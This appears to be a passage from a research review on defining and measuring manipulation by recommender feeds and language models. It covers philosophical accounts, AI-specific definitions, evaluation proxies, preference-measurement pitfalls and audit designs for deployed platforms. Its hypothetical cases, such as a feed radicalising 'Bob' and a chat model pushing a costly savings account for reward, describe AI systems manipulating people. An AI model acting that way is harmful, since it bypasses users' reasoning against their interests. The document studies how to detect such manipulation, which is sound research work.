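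In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), Klenk argues that manipulation can also be completely open. In one of his examples, Zaire is an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why they are there and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk thinks the adverts manipulate her anyway.

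One reply is that Zaire knows less than she seems to. Franklin and colleagues recommend a definition of subliminal techniques that separates three things a person may be unaware of: the attempt to influence them, how it works, and its effects on their decisions and values. Zaire knows about the attempt and the method, but she may be unable to tell which of her doubts come from the adverts. This reply saves the account, but it would also make nearly all effective advertising count as hidden, because few people can trace where their desires came from.

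Klenk also objects that, on this account, there is no manipulation if the victim finds out in time. If a buyer sees through a car salesman's flattery, the salesman hasn't manipulated anyone, and victims who fail to see through it can seem partly to blame. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because we can still blame the salesman for trying to manipulate the buyer, just as we can blame someone for telling a lie that nobody believes.

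### Faulty mental states

Hidden influence doesn't always impair a person's thinking. Suppose Ruth's sister secretly leaves accurate articles about commuting where Ruth will find them, and Ruth decides to take the train. If hidden influence is enough for manipulation, her sister has manipulated her. Some philosophers would say she hasn't, because nothing has gone wrong in Ruth's thinking.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) cites a 1996 paper by Robert Noggle as an early version of this view. Noggle defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to those states. Beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the decision. Someone who wanted Ruth to keep driving could lie to her about the timetable, make her terrified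 of accidents, or keep her mind on the dirty seats.

In the 1996 version, whether influence is manipulative depends on whether the influencer regards the mental state as faulty, so a friend who sincerely passes on a false rumour about the trains is not manipulating Ruth. A feed has no opinion about which fears are excessive, so applying the account to a feed requires an objective standard of fault, which some philosophers prefer anyway. Researchers can often apply such a standard to factual beliefs. If Bob now thinks a secret group controls the weather, they can check that claim, but they have no similar way to check whether he is right to prefer conspiracy videos to gardening. If his new taste doesn't rest on a false belief, anyone who says the feed manipulated him into it has to argue that the taste itself is faulty.

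Nagging is a counterexample in the other direction. A teenager who asks her father for a new phone forty times hasn't misled him about anything, yet many people would call this manipulation. Noggle (2025) replies, in his "Mistake Account", that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. This fits a father who gives in while thinking he shouldn't, but not one who calmly decides that some peace is worth the price of a phone, even though his daughter has treated him the same way.

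### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own definition, someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get you to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons you have for doing so. He first called this "carelessness", then changed the word to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), because a schemer may plan carefully and still not care about giving you reasons.

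The 2024 version also replaces the influencer's intention with a function, which makes it easier to apply to software. The function of YouTube's "watch next" system is to keep people watching. It may offer someone an extremist video regardless of whether the video gives that person a reason to watch. Under this definition, the system acts manipulatively, whatever its designers intended.

Many harmless influences meet the same definition. Parents who get a small child into a coat by turning it into a race choose that method because it works, since the child can't yet follow the reasons. A politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they win elections also meets the definition. Klenk accepts these cases and replies that manipulation isn't wrong by definition, so the parents may be doing nothing wrong. He acknowledges a risk of classifying generative AI systems as manipulative too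 broadly. Anyone who uses "manipulation" only for objectionable influence needs a further condition to exclude cases such as a playlist that introduces someone to jazz.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation can cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 book by Shlomo Cohen that treats manipulation as a cluster of features, including exploited weaknesses, lack of transparency and unwelcome effects. No single feature is necessary, and many come in degrees. Cass Sunstein, in another 2025 book, is also sceptical of a precise definition, but he argues that an approximate definition is enough to support the legal right against manipulation that he proposes. Researchers can measure each feature separately and then say how much of each they think is acceptable.

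### Would the person accept how they were changed?

Philosophers of autonomy usually start by asking whether a desire is really the influenced person's own. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes wanting something from wanting that desire to move you to act. One addict takes a drug while wishing he had no desire for it, and another is glad to have the desire. Frankfurt's test is whether the person identifies with the desire, however it arose. Once Bob is a contented believer, he resembles the second addict, so this test detects no violation of his autonomy.

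In the 1970s, Gerald Dworkin added a requirement of "procedural independence", meaning that a person's approval of their desires must not itself be the product of manipulation, deception or similar influences. The requirement gives the expected answer about Bob, but it can't be used to define manipulation, because we would already have to know what manipulation is to apply it.

John Christman's "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) avoids the circle by looking at how the desire formed. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they paid attention to its development and didn't resist it, or wouldn't have resisted it if they had paid attention. Their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may inhibit it.

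Christman's test can separate Bob from Diana, whose cases look identical in a DR-MDP, because it depends on what each of them would think of the process that influenced them. Diana may have signed up for the trainer because she wanted something to push her when she was tired. Bob might be appalled to learn that the feed chose those videos for their power to change him. We can't infer these attitudes from how they value exercise and videos.

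The test can also be too strict. A violinist whose parents forced her to practise may have resisted every lesson and still regard her love of music as her own. Christman revised the test in *The Politics of Persons* (2009) so that it depends mainly on whether the person would feel alienated from a trait when reflecting on how they came to have it. The violinist would not feel alienated from her love of music, so she passes the revised test.

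### When manipulation produces its own approval

A thorough manipulator can change a person's standards along with their tastes. If the videos convince Bob that ordinary news hides the truth, he may look back at how the feed changed him and conclude that it rescued him. His reflection on the process may be coherent given what he now believes.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, make a similar point with an invented app called Breakthrough. It reminds people of their goals, points out where social expectations have shaped their choices, and encourages them to reconsider. Cordula, an imagined user who is constantly on the app, eventually drops several old friends she now sees as merely conventional company and trains for a triathlon. She reflects on her reasons and endorses them, yet Klenk and Hancock think the app may have manipulated her.

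People's intuitions about Cordula will differ, since she chose the app and it did what it promised. But Klenk and Hancock also give an argument that doesn't depend on her case. If someone endorses an action, we can ask how they arrived at the endorsement, then whether they endorse the grounds for that, and so on without end. Manipulation could have entered at any step, and requiring every step to be free of it would leave hardly anyone autonomous.

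Christman's conditions on reflection help identify influences that weaken a person's ability to think, such as drugs, hypnosis or exhaustion. They are less useful for judging a feed that leaves this ability intact but changes the beliefs and values the person thinks with. Asking Bob in advance avoids that problem, but it lets his earlier self veto good influences as well as bad ones.

Researchers could therefore describe the process to several judges: Bob before he uses the feed, similar people who never use it, and Bob again after several weeks away from it. If all of them reject the process, that is strong evidence against the feed. If the only approval comes from Bob while he is using the feed, that approval may be one of the feed's effects.

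### Definitions written for AI

Kenton and colleagues adapted several of these ideas into a definition of manipulation in a 2021 paper about AI systems that communicate in language. Carroll, Chan and colleagues report that the definition requires a human response that benefits the system, and refers to bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and repercussions for the person. It leaves out intent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too broad, since it could cover a story that plays on its readers' emotions. Researchers can partly infer the benefit from a system's objective, but the paper gives no procedure for calculating whether someone's deliberation was bypassed.

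*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2024 framework by El-Sayed and colleagues that separates process harm from outcome harm. The 2026 paper defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Manipulation always causes process harm, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does and the change is against their interests.

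Akbulut and colleagues measure each harm through a proxy. For process harm, they count how often a model uses manipulative tactics. For outcome harm, they measure how much people's beliefs and behaviour change after talking to the model, compared with people who only read information cards. The count of tactics can't show whether the model bypassed anyone's reasoning. The second measure includes changes caused by rational persuasion, which is why they call it "persuasive efficacy". It also doesn't establish that a change was bad for anyone, since an ethical experiment can't inflict serious harm to find out.

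Kanwal and Tran come closest to a formal autonomy condition with their "reflective endorsement" constraint. Let $\tau$ be everything that happens to a person over the period, and $\theta_T$ their preferences at the end of it. A policy is acceptable only if

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction allowed. Dissatisfaction is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative.

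The formula fixes who judges and when, but Kanwal and Tran leave the measure of dissatisfaction and the tolerance open. Suppose we measure dissatisfaction as the value Bob thinks he has lost compared with the best alternative. Over three steps, the constraint gives a strange result:

| What the feed does | Bob at the end | His total, looking back | His best alternative | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
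| Nothing | original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Video at every step | believer | +300 | +300 | 0 |
| Two videos, then nothing | original | −200 | 0 | 200 |

The feed that converts Bob and keeps him converted passes the test, while the one that lets him recover fails, because Bob objects only after he recovers. A company could pass by showing him videos until the day of the evaluation. Kanwal and Tran mention judging over a window of time as an alternative. If the window included a break from the feed, Bob could recover and object to all three videos. But Diana would also return to her original preferences during a break, so her trainer would fail too.

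Besides reflective endorsement, their constraints include "epistemic integrity", which requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences do not grow on average. This would count against Bob's feed if the videos mislead him, but not against Diana's trainer. Because it covers only factual errors, it wouldn't rule out a feed that made Bob crave cruel videos without teaching him anything false.

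None of these conditions is formal in the way that an instrumental control incentive is. Two analysts with the same causal diagram and numbers should agree on whether the incentive is present, but they could read the same conversation and disagree about whether it bypassed someone's deliberation. The endorsement constraint is written in symbols, but it doesn't specify how to measure regret.

### What researchers could observe

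Carroll, Chan and colleagues explain why asking people whether a system influenced them gives only weak evidence of their awareness. People can be wrong about how a system works, as even its designers sometimes are, and they may say yes because people tend to agree with what a survey suggests. A "no" is even weaker evidence, because someone whom a feed has covertly influenced will say it just as sincerely as someone it hasn't influenced.

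A comparison group can show how unreliable self-reports are. Suppose 40% of people with a ranked feed say it changed what they like, and 35% of people with a chronological feed say the same. Most of the "yes" answers would then have little to do with the ranking. Researchers could instead ask people to predict what the feed will show them next, or what it would show someone else, and compare the predictions with what it does show. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest using poor understanding of a system as a proxy for covertness. The proxy is imperfect because someone may predict the adverts perfectly and still miss their effect on her.

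Disclosure gives a more direct test. According to a definition by Alan Strudler, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is sufficient for manipulation that an influence works only because the person is unaware of it. Before people start using a feed, researchers could tell a random half of them what it selects for and why. If the informed users' preferences shift much less than the others', the influence depended on their being unaware of it. If both halves shift equally, either the informed users didn't take in the explanation or the influence works even on people who know about it, as nagging does. Telling people only afterwards would be closer to testing Christman's question, but by then the feed may have changed how they judge it.

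Sensitivity to reasons can be tested in both the system and the person. To test a chat model that recommends savings accounts, a tester could raise the fees on one account until it is a bad choice for the customer, while leaving the model's reward for selling it unchanged. If the model recommends the account just as strongly, that is evidence of indifference. To test Bob, researchers could show him that the makers of his favourite videos faked their evidence, and see whether he wants the videos less. They would need to compare his response with ordinary tastes, because many of those, such as a liking for jazz, don't respond to argument either.

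Later regret can be evidence that influence violated a person's autonomy. If many people wish, months after leaving a feed, that it had never changed them, and people who left a chronological feed don't, there is reason to suspect the first feed. Regret can also have other causes, such as a new partner who despises conspiracy theories. A lack of regret is less informative, because it could mean that people welcomed the change or that the change was so complete that they no longer see anything to object to.

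### The verdict on Bob

The original example gives Bob's valuations and says how the videos change them, but not what he knows, whether the videos are true or why the feed shows them. The accounts can't judge his case without these details. The table assumes that the videos are false, that he believes them, and that researchers use an objective standard for faulty mental states:

| What happened | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference | Christman's 1991 test |
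|---|---|---|---|---|
| To win clicks, the company secretly has the feed pick videos that will change him | manipulation | manipulation | manipulation | autonomy violated, if he would have resisted |
| The same, but a label explains this clearly and he keeps watching | not manipulation | manipulation | manipulation | autonomy intact, if nothing impairs his reflection |
| A random error shows him the videos | not manipulation | not manipulation | not manipulation | autonomy violated, if he would have resisted |

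In the last row, nobody intended to influence Bob and the feed wasn't performing any function by changing him, so there is no manipulative act. He may still have a desire he would have resisted if he had seen it forming. The reverse is possible with the label, because the feed is manipulative on two of the accounts even though Bob saw what it was doing and let it continue.

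## Can a change of preference be measured reliably?

Researchers can't observe Bob's preferences directly, so to claim that a feed changed them, they have to infer them from what he says or does. Every method of doing this also measures things other than his preferences.

### Five instruments

| Instrument | How it could work for Bob | What it captures | What it misses or mixes in |
|---|---|---|---|
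| Rating | He scores a conspiracy video from 0 to 100 | How much he likes an item he has just seen | His mood, and how he uses the scale |
| Attitude scale | He says how far he agrees with ten statements about such videos | His general liking, with some of the noise averaged out | Beliefs, and whether he would act on his attitude |
| Choice from a common menu | He picks from the same twenty videos as a comparison group | His ranking, without the feed's selection | How strong the preference is, and anything not on the menu |
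| Willingness to pay | He names the most he would pay for a month's access | Strength, in a unit that other people share | His income, and his idea of a normal price |
| Costly action | He gives up a free evening to attend a talk by the videos' makers | Whether he will sacrifice something | Milder preferences, since few people act on those |

To encourage Bob to name the most he would really pay, experimenters often draw a price at random and sell to him at that price only if it is no higher than the amount he named. He then risks missing a bargain if he names too little and overpaying if he names too much.

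These measures often disagree. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four chat models side by side and compared several measures of which model each person liked best. Ratings and hypothetical willingness to pay identified the same favourite 72.3% of the time. These explicit measures agreed with behaviour, such as which model people wrote to first, only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Behaviour may not be the better guide, because someone might write first to the model whose answer annoyed them. If a shift appears on only one measure, researchers should suspect a problem with the measure before concluding that the preference changed.

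### Why a rise in clicks has several explanations

Take the earlier example in which half of Bob's feed is gardening videos, which he values at 2, and half is conspiracy videos, which he values at 1. Under the choice model that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used, the odds of his clicking on a conspiracy video rather than a gardening video satisfy

$$\ln\frac{P_c}{P_g} = \ln\frac{s_c}{s_g} + \beta\,(v_c - v_g)$$

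where $s$ is each topic's share of the feed, $v$ is its value to Bob, and $\beta$ is again his consistency. With $\beta = 1$, 27% of his clicks go to conspiracy videos. A few months later the figure is 50%. Each row below the first describes a different change that would produce exactly this rise. The last column shows what Bob would then do if researchers gave him a test feed with only 10% conspiracy videos.

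| What changed | Details | Conspiracy clicks in his own feed | Conspiracy clicks in the test feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Starting point | 27% | 4% |
| Taste | He now values conspiracy videos at 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Belief | He suspects that half the gardening videos are adverts, which he values at 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Menu | Conspiracy videos now make up 73% of his feed | 50% | 4% |
| Habit | On 32% of occasions he opens a conspiracy channel without looking at the feed | 50% | 34%, if he can still open the channel |
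| Attention | He clicks at random, so $\beta$ is 0 | 50% | 10% |

The test feed separates the menu and habit explanations from the others, but a change in taste, a change in belief and inattention would still give the same result. Researchers could check for inattention by adding videos that Bob has always hated, since someone who clicks at random will click on those too. They could check for a changed belief by labelling the adverts and seeing whether he goes back to gardening videos.

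The choice model solves only part of this problem. The platform knows what it showed Bob, so the model can correct for the menu. It attributes any remaining change in his clicks to taste, because it treats $\beta$ as fixed and has no terms for mistaken beliefs or habits. Even if those assumptions are right, we can't tell from the clicks whether Bob has come to like conspiracy videos more or gardening videos less.

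The problem with beliefs also arises when people judge AI systems. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities also changed the preferences they gave. Someone may favour a risky route for an agent they think is perfect and reject it for one they think is clumsy, even though they care about the same outcomes in both cases.

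*How are preferences revealed*, an economics paper, lists five conditions under which choices are especially likely to differ from a person's actual interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by others, and trade-offs between now and later. Most of these conditions hold when a feed automatically plays the next video late at night, on a subject the viewer has just discovered.

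### Is there a stable preference to change?

So far we have assumed that Bob places a definite value on each kind of video, and that the instruments measure these values more or less well. Research on constructed preferences suggests that people often work out a value only when someone asks for it.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might really have to buy it. For a cordless keyboard, students with the lowest fifth of numbers offered $16 on average, and those with the highest fifth offered $56. Although an arbitrary number influenced their prices, more than 95% of the students ranked two of the products sensibly, valuing the keyboard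 above a cordless trackball.

Ignorance of the product doesn't fully explain this. In another experiment, 132 students heard an unpleasant 30-second tone and said whether they would hear it again for a payment of either 10 or 50 cents. They then named the lowest payments they would accept for tones of different lengths. Students who had been asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those who had been asked about 10 cents wanted about 40, though all of them knew what the tone was like.

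Some attempts to replicate these anchoring effects have failed, so their size probably depends on the setting. But they are a particular problem for definitions that add up valuations, as real-time reward does with Bob's −100 and +100, because the totals need meaningful amounts as well as a meaningful order. Even the order may be less reliable than the keyboard example suggests. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports that people sometimes can't tell whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying it.

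Feeds can also create tastes when preferences are constructed. Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences*, argue that people overlook passing influences on their behaviour and attribute it to stable preferences. Bob might click on a conspiracy video because of its bright thumbnail, conclude that he is interested in conspiracies, and then choose another video about them.

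A feed can affect people's preferences even if they construct those preferences only when asked. If researchers randomly assign people to two feeds and the groups then construct different preferences, the feed caused the difference. But the experiment doesn't show whether the feed replaced an existing preference or supplied one where there was none. In the second case, "what Bob would have wanted without the system" may have several answers, depending on how researchers ask him. They can check for this by asking people the same question in several ways before the experiment. If someone's answers vary widely, they probably had no settled preference.

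### How stable are preferences about AI answers?

Recent studies have found that people often rate AI answers inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same one in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. The sample is tiny, but larger datasets show a similar problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found 683 cases in which someone had rated two nearly identical exchanges with a chat model. In 136 of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

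It's hard to see what preference could explain those three scores. Other inconsistencies are easier to understand. Someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that consistent answers can mislead, because one person may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. If a feed changed what Bob means by "enjoyable", his ratings could shift while his ranking of the videos stayed the same.

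Moral judgements vary too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answers to repeated cases about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case was hard. Some seemed to settle on simpler rules over the sessions, while others varied more or less at random, but a before-and-after survey would record both as change.

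General statements look much steadier. Kirk and colleagues showed people descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used chat models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. But it is easy to agree with a statement when a researcher tells you it is yours. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI answers, then showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. People did not object in 91% of 200 such swaps, and some explained what was good about the answer they had rejected. Researchers could test the 92% figure by showing some participants a stranger's statement as if it were their own and counting how many accept it.

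### False signs of change

Noise is especially misleading when researchers select people for their extreme scores. Suppose ratings of conspiracy videos average 50, and the correlation between two ratings a month apart is 0.6. People who scored 80 the first time will score about 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 68 the second time, even if nobody's taste has changed, because some of them had scored high by luck. This effect is called regression to the mean. A company that tested a "calmer" feed on its keenest conspiracy viewers could attribute a 12-point drop to the feed when it would have happened anyway. A control group chosen at random from people with the same initial score would show the same drop.

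A related mistake may have affected decades of research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. According to an abstract that Bownds (2011) reproduced on his blog, Chen and Risen identified a serious flaw in this method. When ratings are noisy, the choice is evidence of which item the person already preferred, so the second ratings can move apart even if choosing didn't change the person's preferences.

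Participants may also give the answers they think the researchers want, which is known as a demand effect. If Bob learns that a study is about radicalization, he may play down his interest in the videos. A control group doesn't solve this if people can tell which group they are in.

Users can also change their clicks on purpose to train the algorithm. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, with 750 people and a music player they had built. People who expected the algorithm to give more weight to likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who expected it to give more weight to listening time. The songs could not explain the difference, because everyone heard songs drawn at random from the same pool.

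Half of the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end. They used the like and dislike buttons more, skipped more songs early, and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls, such as pause. The instructions did not mention those controls, so a wish to please the researchers does not fully explain the difference. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants reported behaving strategically on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so they wouldn't get too much of them.

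This complicates any comparison between a personalized feed and a chronological one. People know that their clicks train the personalized feed and may believe that they don't affect the chronological one, so they may click differently even if their tastes are the same. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which users click less whenever their opinions have drifted too far from where they started. If real users do this, clicks on conspiracy videos could fall because the videos have changed viewers' opinions, and the drop could be mistaken for a loss of interest. It would be safer to measure preferences outside the feed and tell participants that their answers won't train anything.

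### How many people a study needs

A preference shift that matters across a whole population may be small compared with the noise in each person's answers. Suppose researchers assign people at random to two feeds and compare how much their ratings change. If ratings have a standard deviation of 28 points and the correlation between the two occasions is 0.6, the standard deviation of the change is $28\sqrt{2(1-0.6)} \approx 25$. The number of people needed in each group is then

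$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 25^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{9{,}800}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference between the groups. The 1.96 comes from using a 5% test, which would report a difference in 5% of studies if there were none. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $\delta$.

| True difference, in points out of 100 | People per group |
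|---|---|
| 10 | 98 |
| 5 | 392 |
| 3 | about 1,090 |
| 1 | about 9,800 |

A study with 100 people per group that finds no shift provides little evidence about shifts smaller than 10 points. If a fifth of participants drop out, researchers need to recruit about 1,360 people per group to detect a 3-point shift.

A study needs fewer people if it measures each one more precisely. Suppose the standard deviation of 25 points combines real differences in how people change (standard deviation 15) with measurement noise (standard deviation 20). Averaging four independent ratings on each occasion halves the noise to 10. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 570 people per group instead of 1,090.

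An average can also hide a serious effect on a few people. If a feed shifts one user in fifty by 50 points and doesn't affect the others, the average shift is 1 point, and a study would need about 9,800 people per group to detect it. It would be more efficient to decide in advance who is likely to be vulnerable, such as people who have recently lost a partner, and recruit enough of them to study separately.

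### How long should a change last?

The definition of a preference sets no minimum duration, but a change that is gone by the next morning looks more like a mood. In *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, Yoon and Fong (2019) repeated the experiment with random prices and asked people again weeks later. At first, each extra dollar in the random price raised what people would pay by about 24 cents. The effect fell sharply within a week, then levelled off, and was still 14 cents after eight weeks.

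A sensible rule would be to measure preferences immediately after exposure ends, one week later, and again at least four weeks after it ends, and to call a shift lasting only if it is still there at the final measurement. Both groups should use the same feed, or none, in the meantime. In the eight-week result, a meaningless number had a lasting effect on prices, so persistence alone doesn't show that a preference has changed. The shift should therefore also appear on a second kind of instrument, preferably choices from a common menu.

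This rule would miss Bob, who returns to his original preferences one step after the videos stop. If the platform never stops showing them, he could remain a believer for years without his shift counting as "lasting." Researchers should therefore measure the difference between the groups both while people are still using the feeds and after they leave, and report the two results separately.

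## Which definitions can be tested in a deployed system?

A deployed system is one that the public already uses. Its owner controls most of the evidence about it, so some definitions of manipulation are much easier for outsiders to test than others:

| Definition | Quantity to estimate | Access needed | Who could run the test | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | How much the system's reward rises when users' preferences change | The reward, the training set-up, and data on how preferences affect the reward | The company, or an auditor with its documents | Most feeds that learn from engagement have the incentive |
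| Intent | How the policy changes after retraining in which influence brings no reward | Training software and simulated users | The company; outsiders can run weaker prompt tests on chat models | Researchers disagree about what counts as intent |
| Counterfactual shift | The gap between users' preferences under the system and under a baseline | Random assignment, and measures taken outside the feed | The company, or outsiders with volunteers | Someone has to choose the baseline |
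| Endorsement | How many people accept the way the system changed them, compared with a control group | Surveys during use and after people leave | Anyone who can recruit both groups | Influence can produce its own approval |
| Covertness | How well users predict what the system does, and how far its effect shrinks once they know | An accurate account of the policy, given to a random half of users | The company, or researchers it informs | Even the designers may not fully understand the policy |
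| Harm | How much worse off people are than they would have been without the system | Random assignment and long follow-up | The company, working with health or social researchers | People disagree about what counts as worse off |

The counterfactual shift is the most practical of these to test on a feed, because researchers can estimate it with a randomized experiment without knowing how the feed works. They can use the same experiment to test for harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. This definition also requires a comparison with a baseline, so researchers can compare the same groups of users on sleep or debt as well as preferences.

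Endorsement is harder to test, but users can say in advance what they would endorse. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month. If people with a ranked feed then exceeded their targets by 40 minutes a day, and people with a chronological feed exceeded theirs by 10, the ranking would have caused 30 minutes of daily use that people had not wanted beforehand. Platforms that earn money from this extra use have a financial reason not to run the survey.

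Companies also rarely let outsiders test for manipulation, since a positive result would damage their reputation. Twitter had published parts of its recommendation code by 2023, but not the trained models' weights, which an auditor would need most.

### Five ways to test a feed

The most direct design is a randomized holdout. The company randomly picks a small share of users, gives them a baseline feed for several months, and leaves everyone else on the ranked feed. The two groups would have changed in the same way on average if they had seen the same feed, so any later difference beyond chance comes from the feeds.

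Users with the ranked feed may click on more conspiracy videos only because the feed shows them different content. To detect a change in the users themselves, researchers have to show them and the comparison group the same videos. They can do this in a survey, or by moving both groups to the same feed for two weeks and checking whether their clicks still differ.

Held-out users still have friends with ranked feeds, so a holdout doesn't show what the world would be like without ranking. If those friends pass on conspiracy theories, the held-out users change too, and the comparison will probably underestimate the effect of ranking.

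A platform can also leave everyone on the ranked feed and make a few recommendations random. For example, it could fill one slot in twenty at random from a fixed collection of videos and record each video's probability of being shown. These slots act as a small common menu, so the ranking can't explain a rise in clicks on the conspiracy videos that appear there. To test whether exposure caused the rise, researchers can compare users randomly shown a conspiracy video on Monday with those shown a gardening video, and see what each group clicks on in the random slots later that week. This design can detect a change in users, but it measures the effect of one extra video, which may be tiny.

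The random slots are much less useful for estimating a different feed's effects over months. If one in five random videos is about gardening, only about one in ten million sequences of ten will be entirely about gardening. The records therefore contain almost nobody who received anything like a gardening-only feed.

Outsiders can run experiments without the company's help if volunteers install a browser extension, a small program that alters web pages before they appear on screen. The extension randomly assigns each volunteer a feed arrangement, reorders or hides posts to match it, and records clicks. Researchers can detect changes in the volunteers if each one keeps the same arrangement for weeks and answers survey questions outside the feed. But the extension can't easily add posts that the platform didn't send, and it usually doesn't work in phone apps. The platform also keeps adjusting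 to the volunteers' clicks, so the posts it sends may change during the study.

Researchers can use automated accounts to measure how a feed's content changes, but not how the feed changes people, because the accounts have no preferences to shift. A program opens the accounts, clicks according to a script and saves whatever the feed shows. One account might click on every conspiracy video while an otherwise identical account clicks on every gardening video. If conspiracy videos fill the first account's feed within three days, the researchers have learned how quickly the feed responds to clicks.

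These accounts can still help with the question of intent. Researchers could give two accounts identical clicks but have one also follow groups for people who have lost a partner. If the feed sends conspiracy videos only to that account, it treats people who seem bereaved differently, which would justify a closer look. But the feed may only have learned that bereaved people already like such videos.

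The last design is to analyse logs of what the platform showed and what users did. Logs can show that Bob watched more conspiracy videos each month, but they would look the same if he had already been losing trust in the news. Researchers can look for cases that resemble an experiment. For instance, when two videos have nearly equal scores, which one appears first is almost random. These cases reveal effects on clicks, but detecting a change in the users themselves also requires a survey or a period in which everyone saw the same feed.

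Even the company's logs may be incomplete. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns that firms that personalize heavily create so many versions of their product that they may not be able to recover what a particular person saw.

### Performative power

These designs can also measure how much influence a platform is able to have. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a platform's performative power as

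$$P = \sup_{a \in A} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[d\left(z_i,\, z_i^{a}\right)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of users, and $z_i$ is a current fact about user $i$, such as how many minutes of radical content they watch. $A$ is the set of actions the platform could take, such as adopting a new ranking rule. $z_i^a$ is the value $z_i$ would have if the platform took action $a$, and $d$ measures how far apart the two values are. For each action, the formula averages this distance over all users, then it takes the largest of those averages.

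Suppose a platform can choose between two new rankings. The first would raise everyone's conspiracy viewing by 5 minutes a day. The second would raise it by 30 minutes a day for half the users and cut it by 30 minutes for the other half. The platform's performative power is 30 minutes a day, even though the second ranking leaves average viewing unchanged. Performative power can therefore be used to detect polarization that doesn't change the average.

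However, nobody can observe the same user under two rankings at once, so experiments usually compare averages. The average difference would be 5 minutes in an experiment on the first ranking and zero in one on the second. Both figures are lower bounds on the true 30 minutes. Such a study can therefore show that a platform has a lot of power, but not that it has little.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with low performative power gains little by steering people instead of just predicting them. Evidence that a feed had little power over preferences would therefore count against a strong incentive to change them, but a lower bound can't show that the feed's power is low.

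Existing research on where items appear on a page can provide lower bounds. Hardt and colleagues use a search advertising study in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per viewing, about 21% of the second slot's rate. Extending that figure to all users assumes that the adverts one person sees don't affect another person's clicks.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment on Google and Bing. It was motivated by an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension called Powermeter, which recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the results alone or rearrange them, for example by swapping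 the first result with the second or third.

Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the extension combined a lower position with adverts or shopping boxes, the reduction reached 66% on searches where Google normally showed such items. The effect on Bing looked larger, but the volunteers made few Bing searches, so that estimate is less certain.

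The order of the results affected clicks, so stable preferences alone didn't determine them. But the order could have mattered without changing the volunteers' preferences, because people have limited attention and tend to trust a search engine's ranking. Powermeter also drew a new arrangement for every search, so each volunteer could see all of them. This works well for measuring clicks, but it would make any lasting change in what people want harder to detect.

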